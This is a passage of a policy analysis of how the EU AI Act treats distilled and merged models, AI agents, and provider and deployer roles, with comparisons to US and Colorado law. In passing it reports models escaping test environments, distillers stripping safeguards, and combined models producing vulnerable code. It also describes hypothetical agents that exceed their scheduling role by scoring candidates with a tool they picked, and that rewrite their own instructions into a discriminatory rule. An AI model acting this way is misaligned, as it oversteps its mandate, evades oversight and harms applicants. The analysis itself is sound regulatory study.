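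The White House made similar accusations in an April 2026 memorandum, NSTM-4, about what it called industrial-scale campaigns by foreign entities based mainly in China. It accused them of using proxy accounts and "jailbreaking" (tricking a model into ignoring its restrictions), according to Digital Policy Alert's *White House Office of Science and Technology Policy issued memorandum*. Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* reports that the day before the memorandum, a House committee advanced a bill to list the organisations responsible and authorise sanctions against them.

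In a joint advisory in September, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) named the three companies that Anthropic had accused, along with Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI. The agencies described distillation as the core of these six companies' development strategy, and alleged that Moonshot had used "significant" data from Claude Fable 5 to train its Kimi K3 model. They recommended that American companies detect suspicious use, share information and subtly alter their answers to suspected distillers. If a company wrongly suspected an ordinary customer, that customer would get worse answers without knowing why.

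In the advisory, the agencies date DeepSeek's distillation for its R1 and V3 models to between late 2024 and mid-2025, but they list GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the sources, both released after mid-2025. Their list for Moonshot includes gpt-oss-20b, which OpenAI published for anyone to download. These oddities don't disprove the main accusation, but they make the lists less reliable as a record of which model was trained on which.

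A Chinese Commerce Ministry spokesperson called the accusations groundless and without legal basis, according to Chen and Li (2026) in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, an article in the state-run Global Times. The spokesperson described distillation as a neutral technique that developers everywhere use, including American ones, and threatened countermeasures if the United States acted against Chinese companies. Chen and Li also complained that the advisory offered no evidence. In July, Beijing had countered by accusing American companies of training their models on Chinese ones, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Beijing Accuses US AI Firms of Training Models on Chinese Examples* (2026).

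The accused Chinese firms had not responded as of 20 July (Сизов, 2026, *Китайці стверджують, що не крали іноземні ШІ технології*). Some outside researchers questioned the case against Moonshot, citing a lack of evidence, and some credited the model's own technical innovations (Shen, 2026, *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*). But in September OpenAI also accused Moonshot of wide-scale distillation (Ruberry, 2026, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*).

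The best evidence from outside the two governments and the companies is a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese academic papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents. It found that Chinese organisations use the output of American models in increasingly sophisticated ways to train competing ones (AsiaOne, *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals*, 2026). This makes a blanket denial hard to believe, though it doesn't establish how much distillation contributed to any particular model.

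Both sides agree that distillation is a legitimate technique in general. Anthropic complains that the laboratories broke its terms of service and regional restrictions, and the agencies also rely on terms of use. The AI Act's counting rules do not distinguish between authorised and unauthorised distillation. If Moonshot supplies Kimi K3 in the EU, its duties as a provider depend on the model's own compute and capabilities, whether or not Anthropic consented to the use of its data.

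*Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reports that by mid-October the United States had not put Chinese developers of open models on the Entity List, its trade blacklist, over distillation. Companies were relying more on technical defences. Anthropic, for example, had restricted users' ability to edit earlier parts of a conversation, because distillers could use such edits to extract a model's reasoning.

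### What students and merges inherit

Excluding the teacher's training from the count is easier to justify if students inherit little from their teachers. The American government's position on how much they inherit is mixed. In its memorandum, the White House concedes that distillers cannot reproduce the full capabilities of American models, but maintains that they can make similar models to sell at a lower price, according to the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026).

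Kimi K3 is an example of how hard it is to measure a teacher model's contribution from outside. Сизов reported that its benchmark results rivalled those of the best OpenAI and Anthropic models. If the agencies are right about Claude Fable 5, some of the model's ability came from a teacher, but Moonshot also had its own data, methods and pre-training. Separating these influences would require training a second version without the teacher's answers and comparing the two.

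A student model may inherit its parent's safeguards less reliably than its skills. Anthropic considers students made by illicit distillation "unlikely to retain" its protections against uses such as developing biological weapons. It reports no experiment on this and has a commercial interest in the argument, but the reasoning is plausible. A laboratory that collects only answers about coding gives its student few examples of refusing dangerous requests. Some of the protections may also be filters separate from Claude itself, which distillation does not copy.

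The White House alleges that distillers can deliberately remove safeguards. A distiller can also choose which behaviour to copy. Anthropic found that DeepSeek had asked Claude for censorship-safe alternatives to politically sensitive questions, probably to train its own models to steer conversations away from censored topics. DeepSeek's models would then learn a habit that Claude does not normally have. The research on emergent misalignment that Hacker and Holweg cite suggests that such narrow training could also have unintended effects.

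For merges, simple algebra shows what happens to the parameters. If two companies fine-tune the same base W, adding changes X and Y, an equal average of their models is:

½(W + X) + ½(W + Y) = W + ½X + ½Y

The merged model keeps the whole base but only half of each company's changes. If X contains one company's safety training and Y contains none, the merge halves the changes that taught the model to refuse dangerous requests. Behaviour does not change in proportion to the parameters, so the merged model might keep nearly all of its safeguards or lose most of them. The firm would have to test it to find out.

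The methods that Pacchiardi and colleagues proposed for fine-tuned models could also help identify the parent of a merged or distilled model. A regulator could compare a merged model's ability scores with those of each parent and treat the closest parent as the original. It could also measure how often a student model and its suspected teacher give the same wrong answers. Neither comparison requires knowing how much computation went into the parent. However, high similarity alone would not prove distillation, because models that learned from the same public data can also resemble each other.

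## AI agents: a system, a model or both

The recruitment firm turned its model into an agent by connecting it to email and calendars. The product can write to a candidate, read the reply and book an interview before anyone at the employer sees the exchange. Connecting the model involved no training, so the compute tests for modified models do not cover this change.

### The Commission's position

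The AI Act has no separate category for agents. In *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?*, a guidance page for companies, the European Commission says that an agent must at least be able to take in information from its environment and act on it. An agent "typically" contains a GPAI model, and it is an AI system because it usually has some form of interface. The Commission concludes that the existing definitions of system and model are "sufficient to cover AI agents".

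The word "typically" is there because people use "AI agent" for different kinds of software and the law does not define the term. The exceptions probably matter little. An agent built on a small, specialised model contains no GPAI model, but it is still an AI system. An agent that reconciles invoices overnight may have no user interface, but Recital 97 mentions an interface only as an example of what turns a model into a system. A connection to the accounting software would probably be enough.

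Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, said in April 2026 that the AI Act covers agents, which "mainly" have elements of general-purpose AI systems, according to *AI agents covered by EU rules 'mainly' as general-purpose AI systems* (Bertuzzi, 2026). The Act defines such a system as one that is built on a general-purpose AI model and can serve a variety of purposes. An AI office assistant easily fits this definition, but an agent built for a single job may not.

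The European Commission calls its thinking on agents "only preliminary", but it has sounded more certain in public. In September, after several companies reported that models had got out of test environments, a spokesperson said the EU already had "everything in place" to enforce security safeguards (Soares, 2026, *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*).

### Rules for the system and rules for the model

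According to *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026), an agent built on another company's model creates "two distinct regulatory objects". The table shows which rules apply to each.

| Rule | Applies to | Who must comply |
|---|---|---|
| Bans on harmful manipulation and on exploiting vulnerable people | The agent | Anyone who supplies or uses it |
| Telling people that they are dealing with AI | The agent, if it interacts with people | Mainly its provider |
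| High-risk duties | The agent, if it has a high-risk purpose | Mainly its provider, with some duties for deployers |
| Documentation, copyright policy and training summary | The GPAI model | The model's provider |
| Assessing and reducing systemic risk | The GPAI model, if it has systemic risk | The model's provider |

The transparency rule already affects the recruitment firm. Nugteren's *Operationalizing the EU AI Act for Multi-Agent AI Systems* summarises the draft guidelines on this rule that the Commission published in May 2026. Under the draft, if a provider cannot reliably tell whether its agent will deal with a person, the agent must disclose that it is artificial wherever it is likely to deal with one. An agent that emails job applicants should therefore identify itself, even if some applicants use their own agents to answer email.

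Tools and autonomy can also change the legal class of the model. The European Commission says that either can be "decisive" in whether it designates a model as having systemic risk. Suppose a company trains a chat model with 5 × 10^24 FLOP, half the systemic-risk threshold, and a year later lets it run code and control a web browser for hours at a time. The Commission would then have a new reason to designate the model, even though its parameters are the same.

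It is less clear what should happen if a customer adds the browser. Designation would impose duties on the model's provider, who may not know which tools its customers have connected. The provider could still foresee some such uses, and providers of models with systemic risk must in any case consider how others might use their models in agents. According to Nugteren, under the EU's code of practice for GPAI models, they should test for collusion and coordination failures between agents.

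### How the draft guidelines classify agents

For the uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment, credit scoring and school admissions, whether a system is high-risk depends on its *intended purpose*. This is the use the provider intends, as specified in its instructions, sales materials, statements and technical documentation.

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) apply this test to general-purpose systems. If a provider presents a system as broadly useful and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, the Commission will treat those uses as part of the system's intended purpose, particularly where they are feasible and foreseeable. Forbidding a use in the terms of service is not enough if the provider's advertising promotes it.

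Another part of the draft explicitly covers agents. When several AI systems together influence a decision about a person, the European Commission assesses them as a single system, so that a company can't avoid the high-risk class by splitting its product into harmless-looking parts. This includes "agentic AI systems that coordinate and interact through linked actions", if those actions serve an intended high-risk purpose.

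Adding a human approval step does not take a system out of the high-risk class. A provider can claim an exemption if the system only performs a narrow procedural task, improves work that a person has finished, checks past decisions for patterns, or prepares for an assessment. For example, a tool that writes job descriptions from a recruiter's list of required skills is exempt, but one that chooses the required skills itself is high-risk. A system cannot be exempt if it profiles people, which means using personal data to evaluate things such as their reliability or performance at work.

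The Commission published these guidelines as a draft on 19 May 2026, later extended the consultation to 23 July and planned to adopt a final version by the end of the year, according to Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026*. No final version had appeared by early December.

### Four test cases

The draft makes clear how some agents are classified, but not others. The table gives the most likely classifications for four agents used in recruitment.

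| Agent | System | Intended purpose | High-risk? | Provider |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General assistant that a user sets to screen applicants | The assistant | Whatever its maker's materials leave open | Yes, unless the maker consistently excluded such uses | The maker, or possibly the employer if the maker excluded the use |
| Scheduling agent that chooses its own tools | The agent, and perhaps the tools it picks | Set by the maker before sale | Probably, if it could foreseeably pick a tool for ranking people | The agent's maker |
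| Agents from several firms that decide jointly | The whole combination | The joint purpose | Yes, if somebody intended the joint use | Whoever combined them, if anybody did |
| Agent that rewrites its own instructions or memory | The agent, including its memory | Unchanged on paper | Yes if sold for screening, unclear if it drifts into it | The original maker, unless somebody else changes it substantially |

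#### A general assistant with no stated purpose

Suppose a company sells an office assistant that can "help with any task", and an employer uses it to pick the best ten of 300 CVs. Under the draft, the assistant was high-risk before the employer bought it, because its maker presented it as suitable for everything. It would be high-risk even if no customer ever used it for hiring, since the European Commission looks at intended use, not actual use.

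The Commission's reading of the Act is open to challenge. The Act refers to the use that the provider intends, "as specified" in its materials, and a company that specifies no use has arguably not specified recruitment. The draft itself equates intended use with the purpose "as defined by the provider". It also says that software for comparing tenders does not become high-risk just because it could in theory evaluate a self-employed bidder. That case may be different because the software has a definite purpose, but a court could still decide that a provider that specifies no use does not intend recruitment.

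The makers of general assistants can respond by clearly excluding high-risk uses in all their materials. The assistant would then fall outside the high-risk class, although it could rank the same 300 CVs just as well. An employer that ignored the exclusion might become the provider of a high-risk system under Article 25, and would probably lack the documentation and engineers to comply. The draft therefore covers makers that fail to exclude these uses, but when makers do exclude them, it may only move the duties to their customers.

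#### An agent that selects its own tools

Now suppose the recruitment firm sells a simpler agent that only arranges interviews. Finding free times in a calendar would probably count as a narrow procedural task. But the agent can also search an online directory of tools and connect to any that seem useful. One day it has 80 candidates for 20 interview slots. It finds a service that scores CVs, uses it to score the candidates, and gives the slots to the 20 with the highest scores.

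The agent selected candidates, which is a high-risk use, but its maker described it as a scheduling tool. Providers must determine a system's intended purpose before they sell it, and nobody had chosen the scoring service at that point. The draft is probably best read to mean that open access to tools made this use feasible and foreseeable, so the maker needed to exclude it. The scoring service's provider also has high-risk duties if it sold the service for recruitment, but if it was a general service for ranking documents, those duties may fall on the agent's maker alone.

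Nannini and colleagues advise providers to begin with a complete inventory of an agent's external actions, data flows, connected systems and the people it affects. A provider cannot complete this inventory if the agent may connect to anything, so the obvious solution is to restrict it to a fixed list of approved tools. Nannini and colleagues also want limits on an agent's privileges to be enforced outside the generative model. If the model requested the scoring service, the surrounding software would then block the request. The agent would be less flexible, but its provider could describe accurately what it does.

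#### Agents from different firms

Suppose an employer uses three agents from three firms. One sorts applicants' degrees into standard categories, one estimates their travel time to the office, and one finds out when they could start work. The employer has a fourth agent combine the results and invite five people to interview. Sorting degrees is preparatory work under the draft, and the other two tasks seem equally harmless, but their combined results determine who gets an interview.

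The European Commission would treat the combination as one high-risk system, and the parts would lose any exemption they had on their own. A separate agent that only booked rooms for the five chosen candidates could remain exempt. The employer is probably the provider of the combination, because it put the parts together for its own use. The three firms may not know the combination exists.

The answer is less clear if nobody designed the combination. Protocols such as Google's Agent2Agent let agents from different companies work together, so the employer's agent might find the other three by itself. Nugteren welcomes the single-system rule but points out that it depends on a shared high-risk purpose. The rule does not cover risks that arise when separately controlled agents interact and no single configuration has such a purpose.

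Nugteren cites an experiment by Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt in which Claude 3 Opus and Llama 2 70B produced vulnerable software in 43% of cases when combined, compared with under 3% when used separately. This shows that testing each model alone can miss a danger. However, the experiment was about adversaries who deliberately combine safe models, so it is weaker evidence about accidents between ordinary business agents.

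Working out afterwards which agent was at fault is also difficult. Nugteren reports that the best AI systems in a 2025 test by Zhang and colleagues identified the agent responsible for a failure only 53.5% of the time, and the exact step 14.2% of the time. Human experts needed more than 30 hours to label the failure logs and were unsure about 15–30% of cases. In practice, each firm has only its own logs. Providers of GPAI models also report serious incidents to the AI Office, while providers of high-risk systems report them to national authorities.

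The code of practice for GPAI models acknowledges risks that arise only when agents interact. But according to Gardhouse and Oueslati in *The EU AI Act Is Not Ready for Agents*, the code does not explain how to reduce these risks or whether model providers are responsible for them.

#### An agent that rewrites its own instructions

The last agent keeps notes on which candidates accept interviews and which drop out, and it revises its own instructions every week. After six months, the instructions include a rule to contact people who live nearby first. Nobody at the firm or the employer wrote that rule, and it could disadvantage applicants from poorer districts.

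The system has changed but the GPAI model inside it has not, and the Act's definition of a system allows for such adaptation. If the firm sold the agent to screen applicants, it was high-risk from the start and still is. If the firm sold it to arrange interviews, it has moved towards selecting people while its documents still describe a scheduling tool.

Only a person or an organisation can be a provider, so the agent cannot become its own provider and the firm keeps that role by default. It is unsettled whether hundreds of small edits together count as a "substantial modification". Nugteren argues that the Act's definition assumes separate events, not continuous adaptation, and asks the Commission for guidance.

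Nannini and colleagues go further and argue that a high-risk agent whose behaviour drifts in ways nobody can trace cannot currently meet the Act's essential requirements. If they are right, the firm could not lawfully start selling a self-revising screening agent after December 2027 unless it could reconstruct the changes. Saving every version of the instructions, with a record of what prompted each edit, would be an easy first step. Somebody could then find the new rule, though the records would not show that it is fair.

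### Definitions of "agent"

Nannini and colleagues report that the draft technical standards supporting the AI Act do not use "agent" as a legal category either. They identify five features of agents: planning, using external tools, carrying out intermediate steps without approval for each one, changing things outside the system, and adjusting to results. The European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, describes agents more loosely as systems that pursue goals with limited human interaction. Singapore's governance framework for agentic AI is guidance, not a statute.

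American federal law has defined a related term, "electronic agent", since 2000. The Electronic Signatures in Global and National Commerce Act defines it as "a computer program or an electronic or other automated means" used "independently to initiate an action" or to respond to electronic records "without review or action by an individual at the time". The recruitment agent fits this definition when it sends an invitation by itself, as does a web shop that confirms orders automatically.

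This definition has lasted for more than 25 years because it describes what the software does rather than how it works. It could also be broad because its legal consequences are modest. The statute prevents people from rejecting a contract solely because an electronic agent helped to form it, as long as the agent's action is legally attributable to the person bound by the contract. It doesn't require anyone to test the software. An equally broad definition in the AI Act would give the web shop the same duties as the recruitment agent.

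### Whether agents need their own category

The AI Act assumes that a system has clear boundaries when its provider supplies it, that its risks stay fairly stable, and that each company has a clear role. In *Regulating AI Agents*, Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) argue that these assumptions become unreliable when agents act and adapt by themselves. They also find that most agents are AI systems but are not necessarily high-risk, so the Act's main duties don't apply to many of them.

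In one example, Anthropic had its Claude model run a vending machine. The agent sold metal cubes below cost and gave steep discounts to employees who asked for them. An improved version did much better at Anthropic's offices, but at the Wall Street Journal's it lost more than $1,000, gave away a PlayStation 5 and ordered live fish. The Act does not list running a shop as a high-risk use, so it would not require such an agent to be accurate or robust. That seems reasonable for a snack machine whose owner bears the losses. It is harder to defend for an agent that has the same weakness but pays other people's bills, which is not obviously a listed use either.

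The Future Society, an AI governance non-profit, examined the problem in a 2025 report. In *Governing AI Agents Under the EU AI Act*, a talk on the report, Staes-Polet explained that the Act imposes requirements on both the model and the agent built on it. The report places particular responsibility on model providers because they have the most expertise and resources. According to Nugteren, The Future Society also thinks autonomous action, tool use and coordination between agents may justify extending the Act's high-risk list. Yousefi and colleagues, whom she also cites, go further with a "risk jump", under which any system above a certain level of autonomy would become high-risk, whatever its use.

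Hacker and Holweg, in *A pragmatic approach to regulating AI agents*, would instead direct oversight at the "orchestration layer", the software that coordinates agents and their tools. This would suit the case of the employer with four agents, because the software that combines their results produces the shortlist of applicants. It would help less if the agents had found each other and no single company controlled the coordination.

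Nannini and colleagues consider the lack of a definition of "agent" deliberate. Legislators chose a technology-neutral definition of "AI system" so that they would not have to revise it whenever developers adopted a new design, and agents satisfy every part of it. A definition based on the five features would be awkward to apply, because a company could add a confirmation button to each step and argue that its product no longer acts without approval, even if users press the button without reading. The Commission's draft avoids this problem for recruitment, where human involvement does not affect whether a use counts as high-risk.

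A separate category could also duplicate existing duties. The recruitment agent is already subject to the high-risk rules and to the GDPR's limits on automated decisions, and separate rules apply to its model. Nannini and colleagues count eight sets of EU legislation that may apply to agents alongside the AI Act. The Partnership on AI, a coalition of companies, universities and civil society groups, recommends that policymakers gather evidence through supervised trials before writing prescriptive rules for agents.

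The argument about duplication is convincing for agents in recruitment, credit or education, but it does not apply to agents that pay bills or manage messages, because few of the Act's duties cover those uses. Nugteren suggests two factors that could help identify the riskier agents: whether an agent can start actions long after its last instruction, and how sensitive its tools are. An agent with access to bank accounts might then count as high-risk, while one that can only query a search engine would not.

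The Commission could make only part of this change itself. Article 7 allows it to add uses to the high-risk list, but only within the eight areas that Annex III already covers. A rule for autonomous agents in every area would need new legislation.

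## Provider and deployer: how a role changes hands

The recruitment firm is the provider of its product, and the employers who buy it are deployers. But an employer can become a provider without writing any code, by putting its own name on the product or using it for a new purpose. The employer then takes on most of the AI Act's duties for a high-risk system, though it probably lacks the engineers and documents to carry them out.

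### The two roles

A provider supplies a system "under its own name or trademark" (Article 3(3), on artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 25* page), while a deployer uses one "under its authority" (Springlex, *Article 25 Responsibilities along the AI value chain*). A provider does not have to sell anything and can instead *put into service* its own system by using it for its intended purpose. A company that builds a screening tool only for its own hiring is therefore both provider and deployer.

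For a high-risk system, the main duties divide as follows:

| Matter | Provider | Deployer |
|---|---|---|
| Before use | Manages risks, writes technical documentation and completes a conformity assessment | Assesses effects on fundamental rights, if it is a public body or one of certain private ones |
| Instructions | Writes them | Follows them |
| Data | Checks the training and test data | Keeps the input data relevant, where it controls that data |
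| Human oversight | Designs the system so that people can oversee it | Assigns competent people to do so |
| Serious incidents | Reports them to the authority | Informs the provider first, then the authority |
| People affected | Gives deployers the information they need | Tells workers and applicants that it uses the system |

A *conformity assessment* checks that the system meets the Act's requirements. Providers of recruitment systems carry out this check themselves.

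### Three ways to become a provider

The European Commission's *Article 25* page gives the rules as amended in July 2026. A distributor, importer, deployer or other third party becomes the provider of a high-risk system if it:

- puts its name or trademark on a high-risk system that is already on the market or in service;
- substantially modifies such a system, and the system remains high-risk;
- changes the intended purpose of a system that was not high-risk, so that it becomes high-risk.

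A staffing agency that sells the recruitment firm's product under its own name becomes the product's provider, even if the software is identical. The Act lets the two companies allocate the duties differently by contract. It is unclear whether such a contract stops the agency from becoming the provider or only settles which company carries out the duties.

A system's purpose can also change without any change to the system itself. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a paper from the think tank Centre on Regulation in Europe (CERRE), gives the example of a company that sends CVs to a licensed chat system with a prepared prompt and gets back a ranked shortlist. The company then becomes the provider of a high-risk system.

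The answer is less clear if the company gives the chat system to all its staff as an assistant. Recruiters might use it to summarise CVs, and some might start asking it to compare candidates. Article 25 expressly covers deployers that modify a system's intended purpose. One could argue that these recruiters are only misusing the system, since the provider specifies its purpose, but then a deployer could hardly ever modify that purpose. A reasonable dividing line would be whether the organisation itself has adopted the new use, for example in a written procedure. CERRE warns that a low threshold would turn many ordinary deployers into providers.

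Article 25 has a separate rule for products. If a manufacturer sells a machine with a high-risk AI safety component under its own name, the manufacturer is the component's provider, even if another company wrote the software.

### What the first provider still owes

When someone else becomes the provider of an altered system, the first provider remains the provider of the unchanged copies that other customers use. Its only duty for the altered system is to help the new provider, for example with documentation and access for testing. This duty doesn't apply if the first provider clearly specified in advance that its system must not be changed into a high-risk one.

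That exception doesn't fit a system that was high-risk from the start, so the recruitment firm probably couldn't use it to withhold documents from the staffing agency.

The exception is also badly drafted. It makes the whole paragraph inapplicable, including the sentence that ends the first provider's role. On a literal reading, a company that forbade high-risk uses would remain a provider of the altered system, while a company that forbade nothing would not. Legislators can hardly have intended this, and the rest of the exception mentions only cooperation and documents.

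Another paragraph requires the provider of a high-risk system to agree in writing with its suppliers on the information and technical access it needs. The 2026 amendment added suppliers of AI models to this rule. Suppliers of free and open-source components are exempt unless the component is a general-purpose model. CERRE points out that this paragraph has no exception for suppliers that have forbidden high-risk uses, so they might still have to help the provider as component suppliers.

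CERRE also found no direct duty on a modifier to tell the first provider about a change. A software company could therefore stop being the provider of one customer's copy without knowing it.

### Substantial modification

Article 3(23), quoted on Springlex's *Article 96 Guidelines from the Commission on the implementation of this Regulation* page, defines a *substantial modification* as a change to a system already supplied that meets two conditions:

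1. The provider did not foresee or plan it in the initial conformity assessment.
2. It affects the system's compliance with the high-risk requirements, or it changes the intended purpose that the provider assessed.

Such a change requires a new conformity assessment, whoever makes it. If someone other than the original provider makes it, they also become the provider.

*Recital 128* of the EU AI Act treats a change as a substantial modification if it "may affect" compliance, and gives a new operating system as an example, while Article 3(23) requires that compliance "is affected". The article should prevail, because a recital cannot override the text it explains. A cautious provider would still test its product after changing the operating system, since it cannot otherwise know whether the change affected compliance.

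The exception for planned changes gives providers considerable control over the test. CERRE calls the breadth of the first assessment a strategic choice, because it determines who has to reassess the system later. A recruitment provider that assesses itself could list many changes in advance. But it would have to show that the system would still comply after each one, which should discourage very long lists.

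CERRE illustrates the definition with a retailer that buys a system to rank applicants for entry-level shop jobs. CERRE considers the first change below likely to be substantial and the others ambiguous. The remaining answers are the most plausible readings of the definition.

| Change | Made by | Substantial? | Provider afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Also rating employees for promotion, with attendance data and a new video-analysis feature | Retailer | Likely | Retailer |
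| Ranking applicants for every job, including senior ones | Retailer | Possibly, since the assessment covered only entry-level jobs | Retailer, if substantial |
| Retraining on the last 12 months of applications | Retailer | Not if planned and within the assessed limits | Vendor |
| Changing score weights and the shortlist cut-off in the vendor's settings | Retailer | Not if the vendor assessed that range of settings | Vendor |
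| Replacing the underlying general-purpose model | Vendor | Depends on what the vendor planned | Vendor |

CERRE cites the Blue Guide, the Commission's handbook on EU product law, under which a new assessment does not require the manufacturer to repeat tests on aspects that the modification does not affect.

### Systems that keep learning

Some systems adapt automatically in use, for example by learning from recruiters' corrections. Under Article 43(4), the resulting changes are not substantial modifications if the provider determined them in advance, assessed them and recorded them in the technical documentation.

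A provider can't predict every new parameter, so in practice it has to set limits on the system's behaviour. Suppose it commits to keeping the shortlisting rate for each sex at no less than 80% of the rate for the other. At launch, the system shortlists 30% of men and 27% of women, a ratio of 0.9. After six months of learning, the figures are 32% and 24%, a ratio of 0.75. The system is now outside the assessed limits, so the exception no longer applies, although no one has deliberately changed anything. The provider will discover this only if it keeps measuring the shortlisting rates.

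Limits on each system can still miss problems that arise between systems. In another of CERRE's cases, a hospital connects products from four vendors. System A estimates the risk of surgery, and system C uses that estimate to decide how readily to raise an alarm about a patient on the ward. A's vendor recalibrates A on newer data, following a plan declared in advance, and A becomes more accurate for elderly patients. But C's vendor validated C against the old scores, so C may now give worse warnings. The combination has become riskier, yet it is hard to identify a substantial modification anywhere, because A's update was planned and C was not changed.

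### When a supplier silently replaces the model

The recruitment firm runs its own copy of a model, so nobody else can alter it. If a firm instead calls a model through an API, the laboratory can put a new model behind the same address overnight, and the firm's conformity documents will then describe a model it no longer uses.

If the new model affects compliance and the firm had not planned for it, the system has probably undergone a substantial modification. It is harder to identify who made that modification. Article 25 applies to any "third-party" that modifies a high-risk system, so a literal reading could make the laboratory the provider of a recruitment product it does not know exists. The better reading is that the laboratory changed only its own model, and the firm remains responsible for a system it chose to build on a model that could change.

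The firm could plan for replacements by committing to run a fixed set of tests before it adopts any new model, but this works only if it can keep using the old version until the tests are finished. The law firm CMS's *General-purpose AI models* notes that model providers must keep their technical information current as a model evolves, but that duty does not give customers a right to delay an update. The firm should therefore use the written agreement with its supplier to secure advance notice of updates and access to a fixed version of the model.

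### A laboratory, a software firm and a hospital

Suppose a laboratory sells access to a general-purpose model through an API. A software firm adds prompts and a retrieval database, and sells the result to hospitals as a tool for summarising patient records. One hospital then writes a procedure for using the tool to triage emergency patients, a use on the Act's high-risk list.

| Company or body | Before the change | After the change |
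|---|---|---|
| Laboratory | Provider of the model | Provider of the model, and a supplier to a high-risk system |
| Software firm | Provider of a system that is not high-risk | No longer provider of this hospital's system, but may have to help |
| Hospital | Deployer | Provider and deployer of a high-risk system |

Prompts and retrieval do not make the software firm a provider of the model, and nor, normally, would fine-tuning below the Commission's one-third threshold.

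The hospital's role is open to argument. If the software firm advertised its tool for "any clinical task" and never excluded triage, the Commission's draft guidelines suggest that triage was already part of the intended purpose. The hospital would then not have changed that purpose and would remain a deployer, while the software firm would have been selling a high-risk system without completing the required assessment. The wording of a sales brochure could therefore determine which of them has to produce the technical documentation.

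The laboratory's duties to the hospital are also uncertain. Article 25 calls for a written agreement between the provider of a high-risk system and whoever supplies a model used in it, but the hospital has a contract only with the software firm. The article could be read to require a new agreement between the hospital and the laboratory, or to let each party deal with its direct supplier. The second reading is more practical, but the hospital would then depend on the software firm for information that the firm may not have.

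Once it became the provider, the hospital would have to decide whether an unannounced model update by a laboratory it doesn't deal with was a substantial change and, if so, repeat its assessment.

### CERRE's recommendations and the missing guidance

Article 96 requires the European Commission to write guidelines on Article 25 and on substantial modification. CERRE reported in June 2026 that the AI Office was still preparing them. The Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026), published in May, cover only whether a system is high-risk and leave the duties of providers and deployers to later documents.

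CERRE wants the new guidelines to list changes that do and do not normally count as substantial, as existing EU guidance does for medical software. It suggests sorting changes by whether they are made to the model, the surrounding system, the safeguards or human oversight. This would help engineers, who usually know which part they have changed but not whether they have "affected compliance".

The paper also asks the Commission to clarify:

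- when a wider use within one listed area, such as recruitment, changes a system's purpose;
- how the rules apply to general assistants and agents, which have no earlier assessment to serve as a baseline;
- what information the first provider must share, and who must notify whom about changes.

The amended Article 25 partly addresses the last point by naming documentation, failure modes and test access, but it does not settle who must announce a change.

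CERRE would generally exclude routine updates from the definition of substantial modification, so that companies are not afraid to improve their products. Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft gave support or input to the series that includes the paper, and companies like these would benefit from a narrow definition, though the paper presents its views as the author's own. The argument is sound for bug fixes, but less so for retraining a recruitment system, where a routine update can change which groups get interviews. As a safeguard, CERRE suggests checking periodically whether many small updates together amount to a substantial modification. This would catch gradual changes but add paperwork.

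### Which authority supervises the provider

A change of provider can also change the regulator, because the AI Office supervises systems built on their provider's own general-purpose model. The Office already had powers over such systems before July 2026, under the old text on Mishcon de Reya's *Article 75 Mutual Assistance, Market Surveillance and Control of General-Purpose AI Systems* page. The amended text, on the European Commission's *Article 75* page, makes those powers exclusive and extends them to any AI system built into a very large online platform or search engine, whoever made the model.

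National authorities still supervise AI systems for regulated products, the police, critical infrastructure and the courts, and some systems that banks provide, even when one company made both the model and the system built on it. The AI Office supervises a deployer only if the deployer is also the provider or belongs to the provider's group.

In the hospital example, the AI Office supervises the laboratory's model, while national authorities supervise the software firm and the hospital. If a national authority needs information about the model to investigate the triage system and cannot get it, the authority can ask the AI Office. The AI Office must then supply whatever information it considers relevant within 30 days.

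If the hospital had bought its record-summarising tool directly from the laboratory, the AI Office would supervise the tool, because the laboratory developed both the model and the system. If the hospital then repurposed the tool for triage, the hospital would become the provider. National supervision would be the more natural result, because the laboratory would no longer be the provider of that system. But a literal reading would put the local hospital under the AI Office, because the laboratory still "developed" both parts. If the triage tool were also a regulated medical device, a national authority would supervise it in any case.

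The division also affects people with complaints. According to PPC Land's *EU AI Office opens three complaint routes covering Google and Meta systems*, the AI Office's complaints tool for AI systems covers only systems within the office's exclusive competence. To choose the right authority, a rejected job applicant would have to know who made the model inside the employer's software, and even the employer may not know.

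### Colorado's developers and deployers

Colorado has replaced its well-known AI Act of 2024, so the new law is now the one to compare. The governor signed it on 14 May 2026, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026) page, and its duties begin on 1 January 2027. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) explains that the new law drops the duties to manage risks and assess impacts, and relies on notices, explanations and human review.

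Enforcement may start slowly. After Elon Musk's company xAI challenged the 2024 law, a federal court barred the state from enforcing that law or its replacement over violations that occur up to 14 days after the court rules on xAI's request for an injunction. The state's October draft rules kept the January date, but the attorney general plans to focus on "egregious and intentional violations", according to Crenshaw (2026), in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*. Writing for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, Crenshaw objected that this promise is not binding and asked for at least 12 more months.

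*Senate Bill 26-189* (Colorado General Assembly, 2026) covers technology that "materially influences" decisions about people in areas such as jobs, housing and credit. A *developer* sells such technology, builds a component intended for it, or deliberately changes other technology so that the law covers it. A *deployer* uses it in business. Developers must document their products, while deployers must notify people, explain unfavourable decisions within 30 days and offer human review where commercially reasonable.

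In Colorado, a modification is substantial only if it is deliberate and materially changes the system's use. Retraining that makes a recruitment system less accurate would not qualify. But it would probably be a "material update", a category that expressly includes new model parameters, so the developer would have to tell its customers within a reasonable time. This duty addresses silent updates more directly than the EU Act does. It may not apply to a laboratory that supplies a general model, because a company that makes a component is not a developer if somebody integrates the component into a covered system without the company's knowledge.

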